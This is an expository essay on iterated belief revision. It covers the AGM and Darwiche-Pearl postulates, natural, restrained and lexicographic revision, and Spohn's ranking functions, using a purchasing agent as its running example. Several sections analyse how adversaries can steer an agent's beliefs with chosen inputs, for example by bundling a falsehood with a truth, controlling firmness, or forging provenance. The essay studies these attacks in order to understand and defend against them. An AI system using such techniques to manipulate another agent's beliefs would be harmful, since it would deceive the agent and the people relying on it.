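# Iterated belief revision under adversarial evidence: how stable an AI agent's beliefs can be

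## Possible worlds, stored orderings and the first revision

Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, especially information that contradicts what it already believes. The field grew out of work by computer scientists, who needed procedures for updating databases, and philosophers, including Isaac Levi, who were asking in the 1970s what makes a change of opinion rational. In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) supplied the formal framework from which most later work starts, called AGM after their initials. Whoever supplies an agent with information may have a purpose in doing so, which raises the further question of how far a long series of well-chosen inputs can steer what the agent believes and what it would believe next.

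Almeida and Casals (2026) adapt a textbook example in *From Doyle to AGM*. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. It infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three original beliefs would restore consistency. Logic alone does not determine which one to give up, so the agent needs some prior view about which beliefs to give up first.

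### Worlds, beliefs and inputs

A software agent that places orders for a firm might consider two basic statements, p ("the supplier is genuine") and q ("the registry is accurate"). The registry is the list where the agent looks up suppliers. A *world* is an assignment of true or false to every basic statement the agent considers. Two statements give four worlds, written pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q, where ¬ means "not". With n statements there are 2ⁿ worlds, so ten give 1,024.

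The agent's *stored ordering* ranks these worlds from most to least plausible. Logicians call it a total preorder because the agent can compare any two worlds, the comparisons are transitive, and ties are allowed. Suppose the agent starts with the following ordering.

| Place | Worlds | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pq | The supplier is genuine and the registry is accurate |
| 2 | p¬q | The supplier is genuine, but the registry is not accurate |
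| 3 (tie) | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | The supplier is not genuine, whatever the state of the registry |

A *belief* is a statement true in all the most plausible worlds. Only pq is in first place, so the agent believes p, q and everything that follows from them together. No real agent draws every consequence of its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* reports Levi's answer that the set of beliefs contains what the agent is committed to believing, and that what it actually believes falls short of this commitment. The worlds below first place are *fallback worlds*. Each would become most plausible if an input ruled out the ones above it.

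An *input* is one statement given to the agent as information, whether true or false. Revision also assumes that the situation does not change while the agent learns about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an agent who knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If she hears that it is the book, she can rule out the magazine. If she hears instead that somebody has since put a book there, she should not rule out the magazine, because the situation has changed and her old information may have been right about how it was before. Logicians call this second operation update, and it obeys different laws from revision. In the running example, update applies when a supplier who was honest last year has since sold the firm to crooks.

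### The AGM postulates

AGM represents all of an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which is closed under logical consequence. K + A is K with A added and all consequences drawn, even if the result is contradictory. K ∗ A is K revised by A, and eight postulates constrain this revision.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ A = Cn(K ∗ A), where Cn(X) is everything that follows from X | The agent believes all consequences of its new beliefs |
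| Success | A ∈ K ∗ A | The agent believes the input |
| Inclusion | K ∗ A ⊆ K + A | The agent adds nothing beyond what K and A jointly imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K ∗ A = K + A | If the input contradicts nothing, the agent just adds it |
| Consistency | If A is consistent, so is K ∗ A | The agent contradicts itself only if the input does |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, K ∗ A = K ∗ B | The wording of the input makes no difference |
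| Superexpansion | K ∗ (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K ∗ A) + B | Learning "A and B" yields nothing beyond learning A and then adding B |
| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K ∗ A, then (K ∗ A) + B ⊆ K ∗ (A ∧ B) | If B fits what the agent believes after A, learning "A and B" yields at least as much |

Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021), in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, rank the ideas behind these conditions. Success comes first. Consistency comes second and gives way only when success requires it. Minimal change, the preservation of prior beliefs, comes last and applies as far as the other two permit. They note that revision in this sense treats the new information as "correct beyond any doubt". That assumption is awkward for an agent with a hostile informant, and other rules drop it.

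The postulates require less than the phrase "minimal change" suggests. When an input A contradicts K, the set K + A is inconsistent and therefore contains every statement, so inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity does not apply either. That leaves superexpansion and subexpansion, which make the agent's responses to related inputs fit together but do not require it to keep any particular belief. An agent that responds to each contradiction by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only the input and its consequences satisfies all eight postulates. If such an agent believed p and q and learned that the registry is inaccurate, it would stop believing that the supplier is genuine, even though it had received no evidence against the supplier.

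### How an ordering fixes one revision

What the postulates do guarantee is that the agent behaves as if it had an ordering. Adam Grove proved a version of this in 1988. He pictured the worlds compatible with K as the centre of a system of concentric spheres, each wider sphere holding worlds less close to what the agent believes. To revise by A, the agent finds the narrowest sphere containing any world where A is true, and believes what holds in all the A-worlds of that sphere. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave the result its now usual form in 1991, for languages with finitely many basic statements. A revision operation satisfies the postulates exactly when, for each belief set K, there is a total preorder ≤ of the worlds, with the worlds of K tied in first place and strictly ahead of the rest, such that

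[K ∗ A] = min([A], ≤).

Here [X] is the set of worlds in which X is true, and min gives the most plausible members of a set. After revising by A, the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds in which A is true.

One direction is easy to check. Success holds because the most plausible A-worlds are A-worlds. Consistency holds because, if A is consistent, there are some A-worlds, and a finite set of them has a most plausible member. Vacuity holds because, if some first-place worlds already satisfy A, the agent keeps exactly those worlds. For the other direction, we recover the ordering from the agent's behaviour. For any two worlds v and w, we count v as at least as plausible as w if the agent still considers v possible after revising by the statement "the actual world is v or w". The postulates guarantee that these pairwise comparisons form one transitive ranking.

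The finite setting matters. Falakh and colleagues extend the theorem to every logic with an ordinary semantics of models, and find that in some of these logics, even Horn logic, a restricted fragment of propositional logic, some operations satisfy the postulates although the matching preferences are not transitive. A more practical gap is that the theorem shows that a well-behaved agent has some ordering, but not which one it should have. Almeida and Casals observe that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain an ordering from users, data or experts.

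Suppose the purchasing agent receives the input ¬q, "the registry is not accurate". Two worlds satisfy it, p¬q in second place and ¬p¬q in third, so the agent moves to p¬q and still believes that the supplier is genuine. Even before the input arrives, the agent therefore has a *conditional belief* in p given ¬q. By the Ramsey test, named after the philosopher F. P. Ramsey, an agent accepts "if A, then B" when it would believe B after revising by A. Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2019) give the corresponding condition on the ordering in *A Conditional Perspective for Iterated Belief Contraction*: for every world where A is true and B is false, there must be a strictly more plausible world where both are true.

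The same check yields a second conditional belief. If the input is "¬p or ¬q", meaning at least one of the two statements is false, the most plausible world satisfying it is p¬q, so the agent would blame the registry and clear the supplier. If the input is ¬p instead, the two remaining worlds are tied, and the agent would have no opinion about the registry.

Gärdenfors proved in the 1980s that conditional beliefs obeying the Ramsey test cannot be added to the belief set K without conflicting with a group of plausible postulates for revision. Levi favoured one solution, which is to keep conditionals out of K and treat them as facts about how the agent would revise its beliefs, as we do when we read them off the ordering.

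### Why the second revision stays open

After the input ¬q the agent believes p and ¬q, so its new ordering must have p¬q alone in first place. AGM does not constrain the order of the other three worlds, which can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. Suppose the next input is ¬p. Depending on which of the 13 orders the agent has, it will conclude that the registry is accurate after all, conclude that it is still inaccurate, or suspend judgement. All three responses satisfy every AGM postulate.

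Friedman and Halpern point out in *Belief Revision* that the last two postulates do settle some sequences of revisions. If B is consistent with the beliefs held after revising by A, then revising by A and then B gives the same beliefs as revising once by "A and B". If B contradicts those beliefs, the postulates do not determine the resulting beliefs, and an adversary can supply such contradictory inputs as often as it likes.

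Friedman and Halpern trace the problem to the fact that revision uses a ranking but returns only a belief set, so the agent finishes the first step without the ranking it needs for the second. The theorem supplies one ranking for each belief set but requires no connection between the rankings of different belief sets. There are also many rankings for any one belief set. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Abe holds two independent beliefs, that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree on every factual question, but when both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

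Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, concluded that the AGM postulates are too weak to ensure that conditional beliefs are preserved rationally, and so permit improper responses to sequences of observations. They added four postulates on successive revisions and applied revision to an *epistemic state* instead of a belief set. An epistemic state has a belief set but may contain more. They left the rest of its contents open, and many later writers add an ordering of worlds.

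*An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (Guan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the AGM postulates as Darwiche and Pearl rewrote them. The only change that matters is to extensionality. Katsuno and Mendelzon's version requires the same result whenever two agents have equivalent beliefs and receive equivalent inputs. The rewritten version requires it only when the two agents are in the same state and receive equivalent inputs. Abe and Bob can therefore respond differently without either breaking a postulate, and one agent can respond differently on two occasions even if its beliefs are identical on both. The representation theorem still holds, but it now assigns an ordering to each state instead of each belief set.

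Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed in 1994 that one of Darwiche and Pearl's new postulates, in its first version, contradicted AGM. Friedman and Halpern explain that the contradiction holds when revision is defined on belief sets, but not when it is defined on epistemic states. Revision is then a function that takes a state and an input and returns a new state, so it can be repeated indefinitely.

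### Three things that may be stable

When an agent has a stored ordering as well as beliefs, calling its beliefs stable can mean at least three things. A *belief* is stable against a class of inputs if the agent still holds it after any sequence, or *stream*, of those inputs. A *conditional belief* in B given A is stable if, after any such stream, the agent would still believe B on receiving A. The *whole ordering* is stable if no such stream changes the relative position of any two worlds.

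The last demand amounts to keeping every conditional belief stable, since the agent's response to "v or w" reveals how it ranks v against w. Keeping only the present beliefs stable is a much weaker requirement. Four worlds can be ordered in 75 ways, and 13 of these orderings put pq alone in first place. An agent could move through all 13 without changing its answer to "is the supplier genuine?" or "is the registry accurate?".

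Friedman and Halpern describe how an input can cause such a hidden change, and their case applies to the running example. If the agent is told q, which it already believes, AGM leaves its beliefs unchanged. But hearing q again might reasonably strengthen its trust in the registry and move both q-worlds to the top, so that the ordering becomes pq, ¬pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q. If the agent is then told that at least one of p and q is false, it keeps trusting the registry and decides that the supplier is a fraud. Under the starting order, it would have kept trusting the supplier and given up the registry. Checking the agent's beliefs between the two inputs would not have revealed the change in the ordering.

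### Four adversaries

The stability of a belief depends on which inputs the adversary may send. The *free adversary* may send any inputs, true or false, in any order, and may repeat or reverse them. Against it, an AGM agent's only stable beliefs are logical truths. For any other belief B, the statement ¬B is consistent, so if the adversary sends ¬B, the success postulate makes the agent believe it and the consistency postulate makes the agent give up B. This result is perhaps not very alarming, since the adversary has to assert the falsehood openly and a single honest input can reverse the change. Whether the free adversary can also bring about any ordering it likes is harder to establish and depends on the rule the agent uses to reorder its worlds.

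The *truthful adversary* may say only things that are true in the actual world, but it chooses which truths to mention and when. Friedman and Halpern describe a setting like this, in which the agent's observations count as knowledge. All inputs must then be jointly consistent, so A can never be followed by ¬A. A truthful adversary can still make the agent's beliefs less accurate. Suppose the supplier is a fraud and the registry is accurate, so the actual world is ¬pq. The agent starts with one false belief, p, and one true one, q. The adversary truthfully sends "at least one of p and q is false", and the agent moves to p¬q, which makes its beliefs about p and q both false.

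A third kind of adversary, the *corrected adversary*, may lie only finitely often, and whenever it sends a false statement A, the agent later receives ¬A. The natural test is whether the agent regains a lost belief. AGM alone does not guarantee this, even when the lie was about something else. Suppose the actual world is pq, and the adversary sends ¬q, which is later corrected by q. By the Success postulate, the agent believes q again. But AGM does not fix the order of the fallback worlds after the first input. If ¬pq ranked above pq in that order, the agent ends up believing that the supplier is a fraud, even though the lie and its correction both concerned the registry.

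These three are nested. A truthful stream is a corrected stream with no lies, and a free adversary could send any corrected stream. A guarantee proved against the free adversary therefore also holds against the other two, and all three can use any attack that relies only on true statements.

The fourth restriction is on the channel through which inputs arrive. The *channel-bound adversary* may send any content, but only through a channel that the agent distrusts, such as unsolicited email. Friedman and Halpern mention a way of handling unreliable sensors that fits this case, which is to treat the reading as the observation and keep it separate from the state of the world that the sensor is supposed to measure. For the purchasing agent, this means adding a basic statement r, "an email has claimed that the supplier is not genuine", which increases the number of worlds from four to eight. The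 input is r, which is true, and the agent can believe it without harm. Whether it also comes to believe ¬p depends on which r-worlds it ranks highest, and an agent that distrusts such emails will rank those with a genuine supplier first. This method requires the agent to have the input's *provenance*, the record of its source and channel. If the agent stores the claim but loses the record, or if the adversary can forge the record, the input is ¬p again and the channel-bound adversary becomes a free one.

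## Rules for reordering the worlds after each input

When the purchasing agent accepts ¬q, AGM puts p¬q first and leaves 13 possible orders for the other three worlds. The order the agent adopts determines how it responds to later inputs. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates that exclude some of these orders, and much of the later debate concerns how to choose among the rest.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

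The postulates, labelled C1 to C4, compare what an agent believes after receiving A and then B with what it would have believed after receiving B alone. Each is equivalent to a condition on how the ordering of the worlds may change when A arrives.

| Postulate | Beliefs after A and then B | Ordering after A |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If B entails A, they are the same as after B alone | Any two A-worlds keep their order relative to each other |
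| C2 | If B entails ¬A, they are the same as after B alone | Any two ¬A-worlds keep their order relative to each other |
| C3 | If the agent would believe A after B alone, they include A | An A-world strictly ahead of a ¬A-world stays strictly ahead |
| C4 | If the agent would not believe ¬A after B alone, they do not include ¬A | An A-world level with or ahead of a ¬A-world does not fall behind it |

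The two forms match because the agent's response to "the actual world is v or w" shows how it ranks v against w. If A is true in both worlds, then "v or w" entails A, so C1 requires the agent to respond the same way whether or not it has already heard A. Hearing A therefore cannot have changed the ranking of v against w. By the same argument, C2 implies that hearing A cannot change the ranking of two worlds where A is false. Similar tests yield the conditions for C3 and C4.

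Hunter's *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change* (1991) illustrates C1 with an agent that learns first that an object is a tree and then that it is a pine tree. C1 requires the agent to end up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only that the object is a pine tree.

C2 applies when the later input contradicts the earlier one. It requires the agent to believe what it would have believed after the later input alone. This rules out the failure described above, in which the agent hears the lie ¬q, receives the correction q, and ends up believing that the supplier is a fraud. Under C2, the agent recovers both p and q after the correction.

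C3 and C4 ensure that hearing a claim doesn't later count against believing it. In its starting state, the agent would still believe p after hearing ¬q, so C3 requires it to believe p after hearing p and then ¬q. The agent would also have no opinion about q after hearing ¬p, so C4 forbids it to disbelieve q after hearing q and then ¬p.

For the purchasing agent's first revision, these conditions exclude nine of the 13 orders. C2 requires pq to stay ahead of ¬pq, which excludes eight. C4 excludes one more, because ¬p¬q was level with ¬pq before the input and must not fall behind it. Behind p¬q, the remaining worlds can then stand in four ways:

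- pq, then ¬pq and ¬p¬q tied
- pq, then ¬p¬q, then ¬pq
- ¬p¬q, then pq, then ¬pq
- pq and ¬p¬q tied, then ¬pq

### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

Three well-known rules produce the first three of these orders. Here ≤ is the old ordering, < is its strict part, and ≤′ is the new ordering. All three rules move the most plausible A-worlds, min([A], ≤), to first place, as AGM requires, but they arrange the remaining worlds differently.

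*Natural revision* keeps the remaining worlds in the same order. If neither v nor w has moved to first place, then v ≤′ w exactly when v ≤ w. The name comes from a technical report by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier, *Sequences of Revisions* (Boutilier, 1992).

*Lexicographic revision*, which Abhaya Nayak introduced in 1993, puts every A-world strictly ahead of every ¬A-world. Within each group, the worlds keep their old order.

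*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2006) introduced *restrained revision*. For worlds that have not moved to first place, v ≤′ w exactly when v < w, or when v ≤ w and (A is true in v or false in w). In effect, the agent uses the input to break ties in its old ordering and then applies natural revision.

For the input ¬q, the three rules give these results.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
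|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | p¬q | pq | ¬pq and ¬p¬q (tie) | |
| Restrained | p¬q | pq | ¬p¬q | ¬pq |
| Lexicographic | p¬q | ¬p¬q | pq | ¬pq |

All three agents now believe that the supplier is genuine and the registry inaccurate, so a second input is needed to tell them apart. Suppose it is ¬p, that the supplier is not genuine. The natural agent ranks its two ¬p-worlds equally, so it has no opinion on whether the registry is accurate, although it has just heard that it isn't. The restrained and lexicographic agents both move to ¬p¬q, so they still believe the registry is inaccurate.

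Suppose the second input is instead "p if and only if q", so either the supplier is genuine and the registry is accurate, or neither is true. The natural and restrained agents move to pq and give up ¬q. The lexicographic agent moves to ¬p¬q, so it still believes that the registry is inaccurate and concludes that the supplier is a fraud.

Results in Booth and Meyer imply that after receiving A and then B, an agent using any of the three rules believes either what it would have believed after the single input "A and B" or what it would have believed after B alone. The rules differ in when B cancels the effect of A.

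| Rule | B cancels A when |
|---|---|
| Natural | B contradicts what the agent believes after A |
| Restrained | After A alone the agent would disbelieve B, and after B alone it would disbelieve A |
| Lexicographic | A and B are logically inconsistent |

Each condition is harder to meet than the one above it. All three rules satisfy C1 to C4. Natural revision changes the ordering as little as the postulates allow, and lexicographic revision changes it as much as they allow.

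### The red bird

Darwiche and Pearl criticized natural revision with an example about a strange animal. It looks like a bird, so we believe it is one. As it comes closer, we see it is red. An expert then examines it and tells us it is not a bird. We should surely still believe that it is red, but under natural revision we no longer do.

At first the two bird worlds, red and not red, are tied in first place, and the two non-bird worlds are tied behind them. When we see that the animal is red, natural revision moves only the red-bird world ahead. The non-bird worlds remain tied, so when the expert tells us the animal is not a bird, we no longer have a view about its colour.

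According to Friedman and Halpern, when an input contradicts the agent's current beliefs, this rule takes the agent back to the last point at which the input would have fitted its beliefs, and the agent loses everything it learned after that point. Suppose an agent with no prior opinions learns a supplier's address, then an invoice number, then some bank details. If it now hears that the invoice number was wrong, it keeps the address but forgets the bank details, only because they arrived after the invoice number. Booth and Meyer quote the philosopher Hans Rott's complaint that the second-to-last input "is treated with utter disrespect".

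Natural revision satisfies C1 to C4, so those postulates do not prevent any of this. Booth and Meyer add a stronger condition, which Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher proposed independently under the name Independence. If the agent would not disbelieve A after learning B alone, then it must believe A after learning A and then B. In the ordering, an A-world that was level with or ahead of a ¬A-world must be strictly ahead of it after the agent learns A. Independence implies C3 and C4. Natural revision violates it, but restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy it.

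Boutilier (1996), in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, presents natural revision as a way for the agent to change as few of its conditional beliefs as possible. It also has a computational advantage, because the agent can work out what it would believe after a sequence of inputs by using its original ordering to answer ordinary one-step questions, without constructing each new ordering.

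A later defence, *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023), concedes that natural revision is wrong in some cases and examines when it is right. On this account, natural revision takes an input to hold under current conditions, and extends those conditions to less and less likely situations only until the input becomes possible. Suppose an agent believes a parcel is travelling by air and hears that it will take two days. If the agent then learns that the parcel is going by sea, it should drop the two-day estimate, because a delivery time depends on the means of transport in a way that an animal's colour does not depend on its being a bird. Natural revision drops the estimate, whereas restrained and lexicographic revision both keep it.

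I find this more persuasive as a diagnosis than as a defence of using the rule everywhere.

To use it well, an agent would need to know which of its inputs hold only under current conditions, and the ordering does not contain that information.

### How much weight the latest input deserves

If natural revision is excluded, restrained revision changes the ordering the least and lexicographic revision changes it the most. Booth and Meyer argue against the lexicographic rule with an example. In a wildlife park, we see a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A bystander with some local knowledge tells us that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and is plainly not a bird. Lexicographic revision makes us give up the belief that it is red, because the bystander's remark is more recent than our observation, while restrained revision makes us keep the observation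 and drop the remark.

If instead the creature only seemed to be red and an expert on birds made the remark, we should probably reach the opposite conclusion, that it is not red. The sequence of statements is the same in both versions of the story, so no rule that uses only the statements and the ordering they produce can give the right answer in both.

Darwiche and Pearl objected to the principle that separates restrained revision from the other rules satisfying C1, C2 and Independence. Suppose we believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder, and we then receive persuasive evidence first against John and later against Mary. Restrained revision leads us to conclude that Mary did it alone, but Darwiche and Pearl think we should conclude that both were involved, as lexicographic revision implies. Booth and Meyer reply that this objection assumes newer information should take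 precedence over older information, which the wildlife case calls into question.

Restrained revision also protects an agent's initial beliefs in a way that matters when inputs are hostile. If each input is compatible with those beliefs on its own, the agent keeps all of them, however the inputs conflict with one another. Suppose an agent believes only that a supplier is genuine. It hears that every genuine supplier is on the registry, and then that this supplier is not on it. Neither statement alone contradicts its belief, so it keeps believing the supplier is genuine, even if it hears the pair ten times.

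This result is reassuring if one liar sent all ten pairs, but Booth and Meyer call it clearly unreasonable if ten independent witnesses sent them. They conclude that an agent should choose its rule based on the context, the strength of its beliefs and the source of the input, instead of using the same rule every time.

### Should a contradiction cancel the whole earlier input?

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all satisfy C2, but some critics reject C2. Delgrande and Jin (2012), in *Parallel Belief Revision*, give the example of a party you know nothing about. A reliable source tells you that Alice and Bob both went, and you later learn that Alice did not. Since "Alice did not go" contradicts "Alice and Bob both went", C2 requires you to believe what you would have believed on hearing only that Alice did not go. You therefore lose your belief that Bob went. In a more extreme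 version, an agent with no other beliefs about the world accepts a conjunction of a trillion facts, learns that one is false, and loses its belief in all the others.

An adversary could use this by attaching a false statement to a true one. If it sends "the registry is accurate and the supplier has moved" to an agent with no view on either, a later denial of the move also removes the belief about the registry.

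Delgrande and Jin nevertheless think that the case against C2 is not clear-cut. Many critics of C2 accept C1, yet the conditions that the two postulates place on the ordering look equally reasonable. If hearing A gives the agent no reason to reorder the A-worlds, it is hard to see why the agent should reorder the ¬A-worlds. C2 is also the only one of the four postulates that excludes the agent described earlier, which discards all its old beliefs at every contradiction. And it is sometimes right to drop the whole of an earlier report. If someone tells us that an adder and a multiplier in a circuit both work, and we find that the adder does not, we may reasonably stop trusting what they said about the multiplier.

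They let the agent distinguish one item of information from several. Revising by the single statement "a and b" and revising by the set {a, b} give the same beliefs at first, but revising by the set also orders the agent's fallback worlds so that if b turns out to be false, the agent still believes a, and vice versa. With only these two basic statements, the world where both are true comes first, the world where both are false comes last, and the other two may stand in any order between them. C2 then applies within a single item and no longer forces the agent to discard separate items that happened to arrive together. Someone must still decide how to divide a message into items, and a hostile sender's punctuation is a poor guide.

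Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, instead weaken C2, which keeps the order of all the ¬A-worlds unchanged after A arrives. They require only that the most plausible ¬A-worlds remain the most plausible ¬A-worlds. This is enough to ensure that an agent that did not believe A regains all its original beliefs after hearing the lie A and then its denial, ¬A.

They assume, however, that both inputs come from the same source. An agent loses its reason for having changed its mind when a source withdraws its own claim, but that reason may still hold when a different source contradicts the claim. Chopra and colleagues do not think the agent must recover everything it gave up in the second case.

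### Ranks and firmness

An ordering shows that one world is more plausible than another but not by how much. In 1988 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed attaching numbers to the worlds. A *ranking function* κ gives each world w a *rank* κ(w), which is 0, 1, 2 and so on, with at least one world at 0. The rank measures how strongly the agent disbelieves the world, or how surprising it would be to find that it is the actual one. Friedman and Halpern also allow the rank ∞ for worlds that the agent considers impossible. The rank of a statement is the rank of the most plausible world where it is true:

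κ(A) = min{κ(w) : A is true in w}.

The agent believes A when κ(¬A) is at least 1, and the value of κ(¬A) is the *firmness* of the belief.

An input now has two parts, a statement A and the firmness α with which the agent is to believe it afterwards. Spohn's rule, called conditionalisation, computes the new ranks as follows:

- κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A), if A is true in w
- κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬A) + α, if A is false in w

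The rule shifts all the A-worlds together until the best of them reaches 0, and all the ¬A-worlds together until the best of them reaches α. Distances within each group stay the same, so C1 and C2 both hold.

The purchasing agent starts with rank 0 for pq, 1 for p¬q, and 2 for each of the other two worlds, so it believes q with firmness 1 and p with firmness 2. It then receives ¬q with firmness 1. The best ¬q-world has rank 1, so both ¬q-worlds move down by 1, which puts p¬q at 0 and ¬p¬q at 1. The best q-world has rank 0, so both q-worlds move up by 1 to give ¬q firmness 1, which puts pq at 1 and ¬pq at 3. The worlds pq and ¬p¬q are now tied behind p¬q. This order is the last of the four that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates allowed.

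If the firmness were 2 instead, pq would rise to rank 2 and the agent would have the lexicographic order. If the firmness were 0, the agent would rank pq and p¬q equally and suspend judgement about the registry. The same rule can therefore produce different orderings, depending on the firmness of the input.

It is harder to say where that number should come from. As Friedman and Halpern describe it, Darwiche and Pearl's rule uses firmness 1 for every input the agent does not already believe, and changes nothing if the agent already believes the input. Friedman and Halpern find the choice of minimal firmness ad hoc. Other writers let the user set the number.

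The exception for existing beliefs matters because α sets the final firmness of a belief rather than adding to its old firmness. If the purchasing agent conditionalised on p with firmness 1, its belief in p would weaken from 2 to 1, even though the message appeared to confirm p. Whoever controls α can therefore weaken a belief by sending a message that supports it.

### Undoing an input

C2 and its weaker relatives let the agent recover its beliefs after a corrected lie, but they do not restore its whole ordering. Hunter calls belief change *reversible* if, after any input about A, some further input about A alone returns the agent to its exact previous state. He proves that no rule satisfying C1 and C2 can guarantee this if the agent stores only an ordering and its inputs carry no numbers.

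A version of his argument fits the running example. The purchasing agent ranks pq first, p¬q second, and ¬pq and ¬p¬q tied for last. Suppose a second agent also ranks pq first, but has ¬pq and ¬p¬q tied for second and p¬q last. If both agents heard that at least one of p and q is false, the purchasing agent would blame the registry and the second agent would blame the supplier.

Both agents now receive the input ¬p. AGM requires the two tied ¬p-worlds to move to first place, and C2 keeps pq ahead of p¬q. Both agents therefore have the same new ordering, with ¬pq and ¬p¬q tied for first, then pq, then p¬q. If they then receive the input p, they both get the same result, which can match at most one of their old orderings. Suspending judgement about p would restore neither ordering, since both agents began by believing p. At least one agent can therefore never return to its old ordering through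 an input about p alone.

Ranks preserve the lost distinction. Suppose the second agent starts with pq at 0, the two ¬p-worlds at 1 and p¬q at 2. After both agents receive ¬p with firmness 1, they both have the ¬p-worlds at 0 and pq at 1, but the purchasing agent has p¬q at 2 and the second agent has it at 3. Numbering the places in an ordering would erase this difference, because it would close the second agent's gap between 1 and 3.

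To undo an input, the agent conditionalises on its old belief with the old firmness. The table shows what happens when the purchasing agent receives the lie ¬q and then one of two corrections.

| World | Starting rank | After ¬q with firmness 1 | Then q with firmness 1 | Or instead q with firmness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p¬q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| ¬pq | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ¬p¬q | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

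The correction with firmness 1 restores every rank, because the agent originally believed q with firmness 1. The stronger correction restores the agent's beliefs but not its conditional beliefs, so a correction that is too strong can do lasting damage. If the agent later hears that at least one of p and q is false, it will blame the supplier, whereas before the lie it would have blamed the registry.

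To reverse a revision, the agent needs a record of the old firmness, because it cannot always work it out from its current ranks. If the purchasing agent hears ¬p with firmness 1, it ends with both ¬p-worlds at 0, pq at 1 and p¬q at 2. An agent that started with pq at 0 and the other three worlds at 1 would end with the same ranks after the same input. To return to its starting ranks, the purchasing agent must conditionalise on p with firmness 2, while the other agent must use firmness 1.

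If several inputs have arrived since the lie, the agent can undo them in reverse order, remove the lie, and apply the honest ones again. This requires a record of every input. It fails if the agent accepted the lie with firmness ∞, because all the worlds where the lie is false then have rank ∞, and the formula can't recover their earlier differences in rank.

### What an input is supposed to mean

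Friedman and Halpern think many of these disputes cannot be settled the way participants argue them. Writers propose a postulate, justify it in a sentence or two and test it against examples, but they seldom explain what the agent's state represents or what it means to observe something. The agent might know that an observation is true, or it might only believe it, more or less firmly. Friedman and Halpern argue that until someone specifies these things, there is no fact about whether a postulate is reasonable.

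They work out in detail the setting mentioned earlier, in which observations count as knowledge. The agent conditionalises on each observation with firmness ∞, so C2 never applies and the argument about Alice and Bob does not arise. Whenever A and B are consistent, learning A and then B must also leave the agent with the same beliefs as learning "A and B". This settles the red-bird case against natural revision, because if we know that the animal is red, news about its species cannot make us give up that belief.

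It also counts against restrained revision. Suppose the actual world is ¬p¬q, and the purchasing agent hears two truths, ¬q and then "p if and only if q", which together identify that world. Under restrained revision, the agent ends up believing pq, which is wrong about both p and q. Lexicographic revision gives the right answer here, but this example doesn't settle which rules reach the truth in general.

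In another setting, the agent weighs an observation against what it already believes. A scientist who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones may not change her mind after dropping two books from a tower once. The success postulate, which every rule in this section assumes, then fails.

Booth and Meyer accept much of this criticism. They present restrained revision as one reasonable rule among several, and suggest enriching the agent's state so that it determines which rule to apply. They acknowledge that the agent would then need a rule for revising the richer state, so the original problem recurs one level up. They conjecture that this regress eventually ends but do not prove it.

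There is independent evidence that an agent may need to store more than an ordering of worlds. Aravanis and colleagues (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, show that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates permit more ways of revising than we can represent if the agent's state is just an ordering. They also prove that Independence and Spohn's conditionalisation both conflict with Rohit Parikh's condition that an input about one subject must leave beliefs about unrelated subjects alone. The remedy for the red bird example can therefore change unrelated beliefs, even though the example seemed to be about protecting them.

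Meng, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* that the usual postulates admit too many rules. For example, if several agents that manage a city's traffic together start with the same beliefs and receive the same news, they need to end with the same beliefs, or the system may become chaotic. The paper represents both beliefs and evidence as preferences between sets of worlds, and adds enough postulates to determine a unique result. This makes the agents predictable to one another, but it does not show that the result is correct. It also lets an adversary work out the effect of each input before sending it, as is already possible with natural, restrained and lexicographic revision.

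## What a chosen sequence of inputs can do to an ordering

An adversary who can predict the effect of each input can plan several inputs ahead. The AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates reveal little about what such a plan could achieve, because they govern one revision at a time or two in a row. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) asks which orderings a revision rule can turn into which others through some sequence of inputs. He calls these capacities *abilities*, and thinks an ability may be necessary in one application and harmful in another. An agent looking for minerals in an unfamiliar country should be able to reach any ordering the evidence supports, but the same ability lets a hostile informant choose which ordering the agent ends up with.

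### Abilities

An ordering is *flat* if all its worlds are tied, which means the agent has no opinion about anything. The main abilities are as follows.

| Ability | What some sequence of inputs can do |
|---|---|
| Learnable | Turn the flat ordering into any other |
| Correcting | Reverse the order of any two worlds |
| Damascan | Reverse any whole ordering |
| Equating | Tie any two worlds |
| Dogmatic | Put any chosen set of worlds in first place and tie all the rest behind it |
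| Amnesic | Turn any ordering into the flat one |
| Plastic | Turn any ordering into any other except the flat one |

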